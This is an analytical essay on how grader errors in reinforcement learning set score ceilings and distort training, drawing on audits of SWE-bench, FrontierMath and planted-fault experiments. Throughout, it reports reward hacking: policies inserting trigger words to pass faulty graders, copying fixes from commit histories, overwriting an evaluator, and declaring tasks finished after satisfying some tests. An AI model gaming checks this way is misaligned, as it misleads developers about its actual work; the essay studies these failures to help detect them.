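A model can match errors and still score below the ceiling. For example, a model that earns credit on 60 sound tasks, the 10 free ones and 8 tasks where it matches the error scores 78. So if the developer knows which 20 tasks are faulty, the results on those tasks are more informative than the total. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that the observations available during training are in general not enough to detect wrongly accepted attempts.

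The meaning of a score above the ceiling depends on why the tasks reject correct answers. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to real software, are broken. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the flawed tasks are too strict, too vague or misleading. An honest model might pass some of those by making a lucky choice, so the ceiling isn't necessarily 70%. The same article reports that some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, which could let them pass a task however unreasonable its tests were.

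The estimate of the ceiling may also be too low. If a developer runs 100 correct patches through the grader and it rejects 20, the estimated ceiling is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 71% to 87%. A score of 84% would then not be evidence of cheating.

A policy may also have learned to avoid false negatives, as with the formatting mark in the experiments by Egashira and colleagues. Gupta and Joshi describe policies that answered in Chinese because a checker rejected English, and others that put answers in the box a mathematics checker expected. Such answers can be entirely correct, although an English-speaking user may not want Chinese. In these cases, a ceiling calculated from the starting policy's false-negative rate is too low, because a perfect policy could write its answers in the accepted form. A perfect policy couldn't do this in the 100-task example, because every correct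 answer to 20 of the tasks is rejected, whatever its form.

### Components that conflict

A composite score can have a ceiling below 1 even if every component is measured without error. Suppose a grader for research summaries computes

R = 0.6c + 0.4b

where c is coverage, the share of required points that the summary includes, and b is brevity. Including more points takes more words, and even the most concise writer can only reach b = 1 − c/2. Substituting this into the formula gives

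R = 0.6c + 0.4(1 − c/2) = 0.4 + 0.4c

The total is highest at c = 1, where brevity is 0.5 and R is 0.8. No training method can reach 1.0, because no summary gets full marks on both components. An empty summary scores 0.4, so the usable range runs from 0.4 to 0.8.

This ceiling doesn't weaken training under GRPO, because 0.4 + 0.4c ranks these summaries in the same order as c does. But a developer could mistake a reward of 0.8 for a failure and spend weeks changing the learning rate or buying more computing time.

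With other weights, a bad summary may get the highest possible total. If coverage has weight w and brevity 1 − w, a complete summary scores (1 + w)/2 and an empty one scores 1 − w. The two scores are equal at w = 1/3. At w = 0.3, the complete summary scores 0.65 and the empty one 0.70. The reward ceiling is the highest score a policy can reach while doing the intended task, so here it is 0.65, and any score above it shows that the policy is omitting content.

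The trade-off may be curved, for instance if the last few points need the most explanation. With b = 1 − c² and the original weights, the total peaks at 0.625 when c is 0.75, while a complete summary scores 0.6. Training would therefore push the policy towards leaving out a quarter of the material.

Grader errors lower such a ceiling further. If, in the original example, the coverage check misses 20% of the points that a summary includes, a complete summary scores 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68. To remove the conflict, the developer can give full marks for brevity to any summary no longer than a concise, complete one. The ceiling then rises to 1 if the coverage check misses nothing. An empty summary would still score 0.4, which a minimum coverage requirement could prevent.

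### Other sources of a ceiling

A perfect policy can lose points for several other reasons:

- Missing information leaves the policy to guess or remember what the grader wants. The forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* includes an auditor's estimate that 15% to 24% of that benchmark's tasks are unsolvable because of ambiguities or narrow tests, some of which require a class name exactly as the original programmers wrote it. If four names are equally plausible, a perfect programmer passes such a test a quarter of the time.
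- Missing tools put the answer out of reach. A policy can't report today's exchange rate without internet access, or run a program whose libraries it can't install.
- Time limits cut off attempts that would have succeeded. If 12% of tasks need more text than the limit allows, the ceiling is 88%. Gupta and Joshi note that penalising cut-off responses adds noise to the reward. Leaving them out of training helps when the limit is short but not when it is long.
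- Random outcomes limit even the best decisions. If an event happens 70% of the time and nothing in the task shows when, the best policy always predicts it and is right 70% of the time.
- Score caps keep the top marks out of use. A judge that marks out of 10 but never gives more than 9 sets a ceiling of 0.9. A cap can also hide differences between good models. In Artificial Analysis's conversion formula, every Elo rating above 2,500 becomes 1.

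A policy can also beat its ceiling by luck. Over 100 predictions of the 70% event, the score has a standard deviation of 4.6 points, so a score of 75 is not unusual. A developer who makes 20 independent runs and reports the best should expect to report about 79.

Several small losses can combine to produce a low ceiling. If a time limit stops 10% of attempts that would have been correct and an unreliable test fails 5% of the rest, the ceiling is 0.90 × 0.95, or 85.5%. The effect is larger when a grader requires many checks to all pass. If each check wrongly rejects 3% of correct work and the errors are independent, the ceiling is 86% with five checks and 40% with a rubric of thirty criteria. If the score is the average of the thirty criteria, the ceiling stays at 97%.

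### Small errors near the top

A small false-negative rate hardly matters while a policy is weak, because most rejected attempts are wrong. As the policy improves, it makes fewer mistakes but the grader still rejects some correct attempts, so these make up a larger share of all rejections. The table shows this for a grader that rejects 2% of correct attempts and accepts no wrong ones.

| True accuracy | Attempts rejected | Share of rejected attempts that were correct |
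|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51.0% | 2% |
| 90% | 11.8% | 15% |
| 98% | 4.0% | 49% |
| 99.5% | 2.5% | 80% |

Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues (2026) report in *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* that as their small reasoning model neared saturation, small verifier errors and incomplete code tests could dominate the remaining training signal, often causing learning to plateau. They observed this during training, not in a controlled experiment, but the arithmetic also supports it.

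GRPO makes the problem worse. When nearly every attempt passes, a falsely rejected attempt is often the only failure in its group, and GRPO penalizes a lone failure very heavily.

The relative incentive to exploit the grader also grows as the policy improves. Suppose the 2% of false rejections come from tasks with wrong reference answers. A policy with 50% accuracy can gain 49 points by getting better at the task and 2 points by matching the wrong answers. At 98% accuracy, it can gain about 2 points either way.

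False positives cause the corresponding problem on very hard tasks. If a policy solves 2% of tasks and the grader accepts 2% of wrong attempts, about half of all passes go to wrong attempts. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) finds the same pattern when language models label rule-breaking posts on online platforms. The rarer the violation, the more false positives distort the estimate of how common it is.

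### Error rates that vary

The formula for the ceiling treats the error rates as constants, but they vary from task to task. Gupta and Joshi cite a grader without reference answers that rejected 0.6% of correct responses to the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% of those to the hardest quarter. Suppose half of a benchmark resembles the easiest quarter and half the hardest. A policy that can solve only the easy half has a measured false-negative rate of 0.6%, which suggests a ceiling of 99.4%. A perfect policy would score (99.4 + 51.0)/2, or about 75%. A ceiling estimated early in training can therefore be far too high.

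If some tasks count for more than others, the grader's error rates need the same weights. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* warns that average error rates from a convenient sample give the wrong correction when the grader makes more mistakes on heavily weighted items.

A grader's error rates can also change as a policy learns. The same grader rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one, so its false-positive rate rose from 32% to 83%. If it also rejected 10% of correct answers, a model with 50% true accuracy would score 61% at the lower false-positive rate and 86.5% at the higher one. These figures compare different models, so they don't prove that the false-positive rate would rise in the same way as a single policy trains. False negatives may also become more common, because capable models find solutions that the grader's designer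 didn't foresee. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed a booking task as written, although its solution was better for the customer.

Two models of similar size can also have very different usable ranges under the same grader. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Gemma 4 31B judge two smaller models' answers to exam questions. The table shows Youden's J for each of the smaller models.

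| Subject | Answers by Gemma 3 12B | Answers by Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.642 | 0.671 |
| Biology | 0.181 | 0.528 |

In biology, the usable range was 18 points for one model and 53 for the other. A judge's preference for its own family of models can't fully explain the gap, since Mistral Large, an unrelated judge, had a J of 0.094 for Gemma and 0.382 for Qwen. When Fiedler used one set of error rates to correct both models' scores, the less accurate model came out ahead in one comparison with high confidence. Measuring the rates separately for each model avoids this, but someone has to check a sample of every model's answers.

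## What grader errors do to a training run

A grader's error rates set the highest score a perfect policy could get, but that maximum doesn't show whether training will produce a good policy. For random errors, *Rate or Fate?*, by Rad and colleagues, gives a rule based on Youden's J (TPR − FPR), which is the share of correct attempts the grader accepts minus the share of wrong attempts it accepts. Training can lead to perfect accuracy if J is above 0, but if J is below 0, wrong attempts become more common and the policy collapses.

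### Random errors

The sign of J matters because a correct attempt earns TPR on average and a wrong one earns FPR, so J is the average reward for being right. Suppose a policy has a single parameter, the logarithm of its odds of answering correctly, and let a be its chance of a correct answer. If the advantages aren't divided by the standard deviation, each training step moves the parameter by an amount proportional to

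J × a × (1 − a)

A faultless grader has a J of 1. Compared with training on that grader, the policy needs about 1.4 times as many steps to reach any given accuracy when J is 0.7, and five times as many when J is 0.2. A negative J reverses the direction of learning.

This rule assumes that errors are random and occur at the same rates on every task. The benchmark of 100 tasks in the previous section breaks the second assumption, because its errors all fall on 30 faulty tasks. Those tasks never reward correct work over wrong work, however long training lasts. The benchmark's J is 0.7, so random errors at the same overall rates, spread across all the tasks, would only slow learning.

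Experiments with random errors mostly support the rule. Egashira and colleagues cite one in which randomly flipping up to 40% of verdicts (a J of 0.2 at 40%) did little harm to training, and another that found more harm.

### Planted errors in arithmetic

Egashira and colleagues studied how systematic grader errors affect training. They trained two base models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps on arithmetic questions from Reasoning Gym, a library that generates problems with known answers. Each question involved adding or subtracting three to six decimal numbers. At every step the model made 256 attempts, four at each of 64 questions, and both the faulty grader and an error-free one scored them. No question appeared twice, so memorised answers couldn't inflate the results.

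They planted different faults in separate runs, then measured accuracy on 500 further questions.

| Grader used in training | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Faultless | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
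| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors lowered Qwen's score by at most 3.4 points, but OLMo's score dropped by 13.5 when the grader rejected half of its correct answers. Egashira and colleagues class this as delayed learning. That is consistent with the formula above, in which 500 steps at a J of 0.5 are equivalent to about 250 steps with a faultless grader. However, the runs ended at 500 steps, so the table doesn't show whether OLMo would have caught up.

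Systematic false negatives also delayed learning, even when the grader rejected every answer in English and its false-negative rate started close to 1. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo filled its answers with repeated English words, which caused the language detector to misclassify them. Once the grader began accepting correct answers, the models' arithmetic improved.

### How learning stalls at a perfect score

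When the grader accepted near-misses, its false-positive rate rose to almost 1 by about step 50, and true reward then levelled off well below what a faultless grader achieved. The formula for observed reward explains why the score gave no warning. Suppose a policy is right 54% of the time and the grader accepts 99% of its wrong answers. Its observed reward is

0.54 + 0.46 × 0.99 = 0.995

At that rate, all four attempts pass in 98% of groups, so every advantage in those groups is zero. In the other 2%, the failed attempts are more than 10% off. Training can still correct large mistakes, but it no longer distinguishes a small mistake from a right answer.

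On a chart of observed reward, this run would look like a success because the reward would rise quickly and then stay near 1. This is an example of the detection problem that Moya and colleagues describe.

Some of Qwen's rise from 20.6% to 69.2% before the plateau may have come from more consistent outputs rather than better arithmetic. The 20.6% was measured before training at a sampling temperature of 1, the setting used in training. At 0.6, which makes a model's outputs less random, the untrained model already scored 53.3%.

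### Plateau or collapse

The words "Certainly" and "python" had very different effects because the models worked them into their answers differently. The models opened with "Certainly" and then did the sum mostly as before, but with "python" they wrote something resembling a program and made up its output.

A small model shows how this leads to collapse. Suppose a share s of attempts contains the trigger word and always passes. Attempts with the word are right with probability q, and attempts without it are right with probability p. Then

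observed reward = s + (1 − s)p

true reward = sq + (1 − s)p

If s rises by one percentage point, observed reward rises by 1 − p points and true reward changes by q − p points. The grader therefore always rewards using the word more often, even though true reward falls when answers with the word are less accurate than answers without it.

Suppose p is 0.2, q is 0.02 and s starts at 1%. The grader at first accepts only 1.2% of wrong answers, so J is 0.99 and the grader looks excellent. If training puts the word in every answer before p improves, observed reward rises to 1 and true reward falls to 0.02. J falls to 0 but no lower, because the grader still accepts every correct answer. At every point before J reaches 0, the rule for random errors would predict successful learning.

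Egashira and colleagues distinguish helpful from harmful triggers by their conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that attempts containing the trigger would get from a faultless grader. A positive value means attempts with the trigger tend to be better than the others in their group. They then trained OLMo about 60 times, each with a different short phrase as the trigger. Four of the runs show the pattern.

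| Trigger phrase | Attempts containing it before training | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

The first two phrases were about equally common, so the grader's starting error rates were similar, but one run reached a plateau and the other collapsed. "Reason step by" comes from the instructions, and the policy ended up repeating the instructions and never answering. "Let me verify" also had a negative conditional advantage, but it was rarer, and the policy learned to answer correctly without it. A run can still collapse when the phrase is rare, though, because Egashira and colleagues also observed total collapse from a very low starting false-positive rate.

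A stricter grader can make the outcome worse. In one test, the researchers halved the range of near-misses the grader accepted by keeping only those on one side of the right answer. The starting false-positive rate fell, but the final result was worse, especially for OLMo. Suppose the right answer is 100 and a policy's answers miss its target by up to 5 in either direction. If the grader accepts anything from 90 to 110, aiming at 100 always works. If it accepts only 100 to 110, aiming at 100 fails about half the time while aiming at 105 always works, so the grader rewards a consistent overestimate.

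A grader fault that ruins one model's training can be harmless to another's. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, never wrote "python", so the fault triggered by that word didn't affect it. But its true reward fell when the grader accepted near-misses, unless the tolerance was as small as 0.01%.

The effect also depends on how often the exploit works. When "python" earned a false pass only half the time, training went almost as well as with a faultless grader. At 80%, learning was much slower, and Qwen's true reward fell at first, then began to recover after about 100 steps. One explanation is that once accuracy exceeds 80%, honest arithmetic earns more reward than an exploit that works 80% of the time, though it can never earn more than an exploit that always works.

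The main pattern held over three random seeds, with two other training algorithms and on a 32-billion-parameter model. But all of these experiments used the same kind of sum, and the researchers had designed the faults.

### Natural leaks in a coding benchmark

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) studied faults already present in an existing test suite. Zhang preregistered the main comparison, fixing the hypothesis and analysis before collecting data. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 250 exercises from MBPP. One set of runs took its reward from MBPP's original tests, about three per exercise, and the other from a separate collection of about 105 tests per exercise. Each set used five random seeds, and each run lasted 400 steps.

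| | Original tests | Larger test collection |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward in training | 59% | 50% |
| Difference in training reward | +8.37 points | |
| Difference on 292 unseen tasks | | +0.20 points |

The model trained with the original tests looked much better by training reward, but there was almost no difference on unseen tasks, which Zhang always scored with the larger kind of test suite. The gap there was 0.20 points, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.42 to +0.74, well within the 1.5-point limit Zhang had set beforehand for a harmless effect.

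The model also did not exploit the leaks more as training went on. False positives made up 14.5% of rewarded attempts in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. Zhang also ran two other small models for 800 steps and found no increase, although the test on one of them could easily have missed a moderate rise.

About half of all the false positives came from just 18 of the 250 exercises. In the 77 exercises that Zhang had marked as leaky before training, 45.9% of rewarded attempts were false positives, compared with 2.1% in the rest.

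Zhang then examined all 2,821 false positives and found that the code was wrong in 47.6% of them. The others included correct programs that a faulty extra test had rejected, cases with invalid test inputs, and programs that ran out of time. The experiment therefore compares two imperfect graders, and the larger test collection may also have hindered learning through its own errors.

Even the wrong programs seem to predate training, since untrained models produced the same characteristic wrong outputs. When a right and a wrong program both pass in the same group, they get the same advantage, so the reward doesn't favour the wrong one. In 11.9% of groups with at least one pass, every pass was false, so only wrong programs got a positive advantage. Even so, the policy didn't settle on a standard cheat. The most persistent leak let through 55 programs that Zhang confirmed as wrong, and all 55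 were different.

The small difference on unseen tasks is only partly reassuring, because training taught the models little in either case. Accuracy rose by 2.3 to 2.9 points on unseen MBPP exercises and by 1.6 to 1.7 on HumanEval+, another set of programming tasks. The average gain was about 2 points, so a loss of 1.5 would have wiped out most of it. The upper end of the confidence interval, 0.74 points, is more than a third of the gain. The experiment rules out a large loss of ability, but grader errors could still have removed a substantial share of what training could have added.

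### Why one fault ruins training and another does little

Model size and length of training don't explain the different results. The smaller model in the arithmetic experiments had 1.7 billion parameters, close to the size of Zhang's, and it collapsed within 500 steps.

A more likely reason is that the exploits differ in how widely they work. In the arithmetic experiments, a single habit passed every question, so each false pass reinforced behaviour that also earned reward on the next question. A wrong program that passes the three tests of one MBPP exercise usually fails the tests of any other, so the policy would have to learn a separate wrong answer for each leaky exercise, and most exercises had no measured leak.

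The wrong programs also seem to have been real attempts at a solution, since Zhang found no sign of deliberate tricks, such as code written to interfere with the tests. Such programs contain much of what a correct solution needs, so rewarding them should do less damage than rewarding made-up program output. Among the cases Egashira and colleagues tested, these programs should be more like "Certainly" than "python", although Zhang didn't measure conditional advantage.

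How much the model has left to learn also matters. Training with a faultless grader added 65 points to Qwen's arithmetic score and 77 to OLMo's, so a run that stalled early missed a large gain. In Zhang's experiment, a stalled run could miss only about 2 points. This may explain why no plateau was visible, but not why there was no collapse, since a collapse could have destroyed abilities the model already had.

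If this account is right, a fault in a part of the environment that all tasks share is more dangerous than a weak test in one task. The evaluator that Phi-4-mini learned to overwrite had such a fault, because the same trick worked every time. Neither study varied how many tasks a single exploit could pass, so this is still a prediction. An experiment could test it by planting the same number of false positives in two training runs, with one trigger for all tasks in the first run and a different trigger for each task in the second.

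### Whether repair improves learning

Egashira and colleagues tried using the faultless grader for some steps and the faulty one for the rest. With faults that caused a plateau, using the faultless grader at one step in ten restored most of the lost learning. With the "python" fault, training still collapsed at that rate, only more slowly, and preventing the collapse required the faultless grader at every second step.

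The policy usually kept the trigger habit even when the repair worked. It learned to combine the trigger with correct arithmetic, so the faulty grader passed everything and all later learning came from the faultless steps. A developer who can afford an expensive grader only occasionally could use it for this kind of repair, but would need to know beforehand whether the fault leads to a plateau or a collapse.

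Another option is to remove faulty environments. In *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026) did this with TMax, a collection of about 14,400 synthetic tasks for models that work at a command line. GPT-5.4 read each task's instructions, tests and set-up files, and judged only 35.8% of the tasks sound. The most common fault, in 40.4%, was a test that a model could pass without doing the work. GPT-5.4 then tried each remaining task twice, and the researchers dropped those it never solved, which left about 3,500.

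They trained four models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, on this smaller set. The gains over the untrained models were on average 106% larger on Terminal-Bench-Lite and 30% larger on Terminal-Bench 2.1 than those from the full collection. This is the most direct evidence that the quality of environments can matter more than their number, but it doesn't isolate the effect of grader repair, because Yao and colleagues took the results for the full collection from TMax's own report and changed some of the training set-up, such as where the tasks ran.

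The filter also removed roughly a third of the 5,200 or so tasks that passed the first check, because GPT-5.4 couldn't solve them. A small model would probably fail every attempt at such tasks and learn nothing from them, so leaving them out saves computing time even if their graders are perfect. Three training runs would separate the effect of task difficulty from that of grader errors: one on 3,500 tasks drawn at random, one on 3,500 solvable tasks with faulty graders, and one on 3,500 solvable tasks with sound graders.

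The filtered set also had faults. Claude Opus 4.8 judged a sample of the tasks without seeing GPT-5.4's verdicts. It agreed on 94 of the 105 tasks that GPT-5.4 had called defective, but on only 6 of the 15 that GPT-5.4 had called sound. The sample is small, but it suggests that the improvement came from reducing defects rather than eliminating them.

Dropping many tasks may have done little harm in any case. In another of Yao and colleagues' experiments, training on all eight subject areas raised the share of unseen tasks solved from 32.3% to 53.9%. Training on only two of them, with about 800 tasks, still raised it to 49.2%.

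The starting model affected the outcome here too. An early experiment used a different collection, only 10.1% of which GPT-5.4 judged sound. Half the reward depended on the share of tests passed and half on passing all of them. A model previously trained on a narrow range of skills got higher rewards but did worse on outside benchmarks, apparently because it had learned to satisfy some of the tests and then declare the task finished. A model previously trained on a broader range improved on the outside benchmarks under the same reward. Yao and colleagues suggest that a model that can do the work has less need for shortcuts.

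A developer with limited time for repairs may do better to start with the defects most likely to block a task than with the most common ones. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had a language model generate 500 websites, such as shops and banks, for training agents that use a browser. The sites had 12.4 defects each on average, and 51.4% of the tasks were impossible. The most common defects were invalid content, such as a malformed date, and structural problems, such as broken links. Missing steps or controls that made a task impossible were less common, but they were the most likely to stop an agent from finishing.

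That finding is partly true by definition, because the researchers recorded a feasibility defect when no sequence of actions within their search limit could complete the task. When several kinds of defect blocked the same task, they also attributed the failure to feasibility first. Their training results are better evidence. They repaired the sites with different checks switched off and trained a small policy on each version.

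| Check left out | Defects per site | Possible tasks | Policy's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3 | 94.8% | 58.7% |
| Consistency between pages | 5.8 | 84.3% | 48.8% |
| Feasibility of tasks | 4.9 | 75.6% | 38.5% |

Removing the feasibility check left fewer defects than removing the consistency check, but the policy did 10 points worse. If the test sites contained impossible tasks, those tasks may also have lowered the success rate directly. Dividing each success rate by the share of possible tasks to correct for this gives 62% with all checks and 51% without the feasibility check, so a gap of about 11 points would remain.

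A lower defect count didn't always make the sites easier for people to use. When Zhang and colleagues applied only simple rule-based checks and repairs, defects fell from 12.4 to 9.8 per site. Slightly more tasks became possible, but the share of tasks that human testers completed fell from 36.9% to 27.2%.

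## Telling a defective environment from a training failure

When observed reward stops rising, a developer has to decide whether to repair the environment or change the training. Tuning can't teach a policy to pass a test that rejects every correct answer, and repairing tests won't help if each update changes the policy too much. The reward curve rarely shows which change is needed, because different faults can flatten it at the same height.

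### Rival explanations of a plateau

When training does not improve a model, the environment may be defective. The grader may reject correct work or accept wrong work, or the task may leave out something the model needs. The tasks may also be sound but so easy or so hard that all the attempts in a group get the same score, which makes every advantage zero. The model may be unable to do the work, or it may be able to but never try the approach that works, which researchers call poor exploration. The fault may also lie in the optimiser, which turns advantages into changes to the model.

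Washbourne and colleagues typically traced plateaus in training ZAYA1-8B to prompts that were too easy, prompts that were effectively impossible within the budget for attempts, or faults in the grader or the data that made a shortcut easier than real reasoning. They don't report how often each cause occurred.

The list also omits a problem they describe elsewhere from their own project, a numerical mismatch that tends to show up as slow learning, instability or a plateau. One program generated the attempts and another calculated the updates, and small rounding differences between the two could send a token through a different part of the network. The second program then computed its update for a slightly different model from the one that had written the attempt. Once the second program reused the first's routing, the team could train at learning rates that had previously been unstable.

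Each explanation predicts something that the others don't.

| Explanation | Observation that would separate it from the rest |
|---|---|
| Grader rejects correct work | Attempts that experts judge correct fail |
| Grader accepts wrong work | Observed reward is high, but a better grader fails many of the same attempts |
| Task lacks information or tools | A skilled person with only the policy's materials can't solve it either, and adding the missing item raises the pass rate |
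| Tasks too easy | Nearly all attempts pass, and a better grader agrees |
| Tasks too hard | Nearly all attempts fail, a stronger model passes honestly, and learning resumes on easier versions |
| Limited capability | The policy still fails with hints and after practice on easier versions, while a larger model with the same training succeeds |
| Poor exploration | The policy almost never tries the right approach, but finishes the task when someone supplies the first step |
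| Faulty optimiser | Learning resumes from the same saved model, on the same tasks, when only the training settings change |

The rows overlap. A task is too hard only relative to a particular policy, for example one that lacks the capability or explores poorly. Hints can mislead, because a hint that gives away most of the answer will help almost any model. More than one explanation may also apply to the same run, for instance if a fifth of the tasks are broken and another third are too easy.

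Difficulty is the easiest explanation to check, since the training records already contain each group's pass rate. Washbourne and colleagues used 400 puzzle generators with adjustable difficulty for one stage of training. A generator's puzzles became harder when more than 70% of the attempts in a group passed and easier when all of them failed. When difficulty adjusts this way, the pass rate can stay flat while the policy improves, so the developer has to watch the difficulty setting instead of the reward.

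### How little a few failures prove

When a policy never solves a task, the task may be broken, or the policy may only have been unlucky. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)ⁿ.

| True success rate | 4 failures in 4 | 16 failures in 16 | 64 failures in 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 41% | 3% | almost 0% |
| 5% | 81% | 44% | 4% |
| 1% | 96% | 85% | 53% |

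Four failures are therefore very weak evidence of a defect. A policy that solves a task half the time will still fail it four times in a row 6% of the time. Yao and colleagues dropped command-line tasks that GPT-5.4 failed twice. By the same arithmetic, that filter would discard 64% of the tasks that GPT-5.4 solves one time in five.

Sixty-four failures are much better evidence, but in a large collection the policy will still fail every attempt at some sound tasks by chance. Out of 1,000 sound tasks with a 5% success rate, it would fail all 64 attempts on about 38. The strength of the evidence also depends on how hard the sound tasks are. Suppose a tenth of the tasks are impossible and the policy solves each of the others 5% of the time. After 64 failures, the probability that a task is impossible rises from 10% to 75%. If the policy solves the others only 1% of the time, the probability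 rises to just 17%.

Reading the failed attempts is usually more informative than collecting more of them. If four attempts fail for different reasons, the task may be hard. If all four contain a plausible fix but fail because the tests import a function whose name the task description never mentions, the tests are probably defective.

### Flawed tests in SWE-bench Verified

That last example comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. Its scores were levelling off in early 2026, when the best had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any flaw they reported.

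The audit found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5%, the tests enforced implementation details that the task didn't require, such as the unmentioned function name. In 18.8%, they checked for features that the description left out. One problem, for instance, came from a code change that fixed three bugs in a mathematics library. The description covered only one of the bugs but the tests covered all three, so models often fixed the described bug and still failed. A further 5.1% had other flaws.

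The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI chose, which were ones o3 struggled with. It corresponds to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. If no honest model could pass any of those and every other problem were sound, the ceiling would be 83.6%, only 2.7 points above the best score at the time. The tests are therefore a good explanation for much of the slowdown, but not all of it, since OpenAI described the flawed problems as "extremely difficult or impossible", and a model can sometimes guess what an unreasonable test requires.

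A stronger model can also pass by reproducing an answer from its training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't explicitly specify, and the model's reasoning included roughly which release of the software had introduced it. All the frontier models that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. A stronger model's success is therefore evidence that a task is hard rather than defective only if the model worked out the answer from the task itself.

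These flaws remained even though three experts had reviewed every problem in 2024, when OpenAI picked the 500 from a larger set to exclude problems with such flaws. The later audit could also use the record of which problems a capable model kept failing.

### Errors in FrontierMath

A defect is even harder to notice when everyone expects the model to fail. FrontierMath is a collection of original mathematics problems that typically take a specialist hours, or days for the hardest ones. A model that fails nearly all of them looks as if it just isn't good enough at mathematics yet. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It believed most of the flags were valid, but planned a thorough human review before publishing new scores.

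The corrected version appeared on 12 June. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), it addressed errors in 42% of the problems and left a set of 338. The reference site systems-analysis.ru gives matching numbers, reporting that Epoch AI corrected 135 of 350 problems and removed 12. May's figure of "about a third" counted only fatal errors, so the difference between it and 42% isn't evidence that the automated review missed anything.

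Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a digest of Epoch AI's posts, reports that scores rose across the board after the corrections, while the ranking of models stayed broadly similar. The errors had apparently lowered all the models' scores to a similar extent. A ranking that agrees with other benchmarks is therefore poor evidence that the tasks are sound, because it may put the models in the right order while the scores greatly understate what they can do.

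A low pass rate on a problem set known to be hard doesn't establish that the policy lacks ability, because the reference answers may be wrong. Someone has to check those answers first.

### Missing information in a reading task

In some environments the grader and the answer key are both correct, but nobody could do the task with the materials provided. The 2025 study *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* concluded that reinforcement learning from human feedback can make models more persuasive without making them more accurate. In one experiment, a model read a long story, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. During training the reward rose while accuracy fell from about 52% to 50%.

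Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) reran that experiment in order to build on it. They report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the trained model gave the same letter, always A or always B, in about 98% of its answers. The original team's starting model already answered B 88.5% of the time.

The code cut each story off after a few hundred words. GPT-4o compared the full and shortened versions and judged that about 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model scored the argument without access to the story, so it could not check whether the argument was true. Training could therefore reward persuasive writing but not correct reading.

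Even a perfect reader would have scored only 56% or 57%, by answering the remaining 12% to 14% of questions and guessing the rest. A result near 50% is therefore weak evidence of how well the model could read or what it preferred to do.

Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full story, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, and asked the model to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. To find out which change mattered, they kept the new model but went back to the shortened stories and hid the story from the reward model again, and accuracy stayed close to chance. This is strong evidence that missing information had stopped the model from learning the task. The constant answer alone could also have been a sign of poor exploration.

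The evidence about misleading behaviour is weaker. Chandna and colleagues attribute the reward hacking they reproduced entirely to the missing information, but their control run contradicts this. In that run, the information was missing again, yet accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the new model or the new prompt must have contributed to the change. They also tested only one of the original study's settings and didn't repeat its experiments with human judges. The original study's first author told them that judges in earlier work hadn't seen the full story either. They reply that those judges had other help and that the published study doesn't mention the restriction. They don't dispute that training on human approval can reward deception.

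### Broken tasks and an 80.3% score

OpenAI estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken, yet the best score on the 731 public tasks had climbed from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. These figures alone don't show that the ceiling was 70% or that models must have cheated on at least a tenth of the benchmark.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because "broken" covers opposite faults. Some broken tasks can make correct work fail, but others have tests that check too little, which lets incomplete work pass and doesn't lower the ceiling.

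OpenAI reviewed the suspicious tasks twice, once with AI agents supervised by a researcher and once with five software engineers per task. Separating out the lax tests gives a better estimate of the ceiling.

| | AI agents and researcher | Software engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 | 249 |
| Of these, mainly lax tests | 30 | 69 |
| Tasks that may reject correct work | 170 | 180 |
| Highest score without passing any of the latter | 76.7% | 75.4% |

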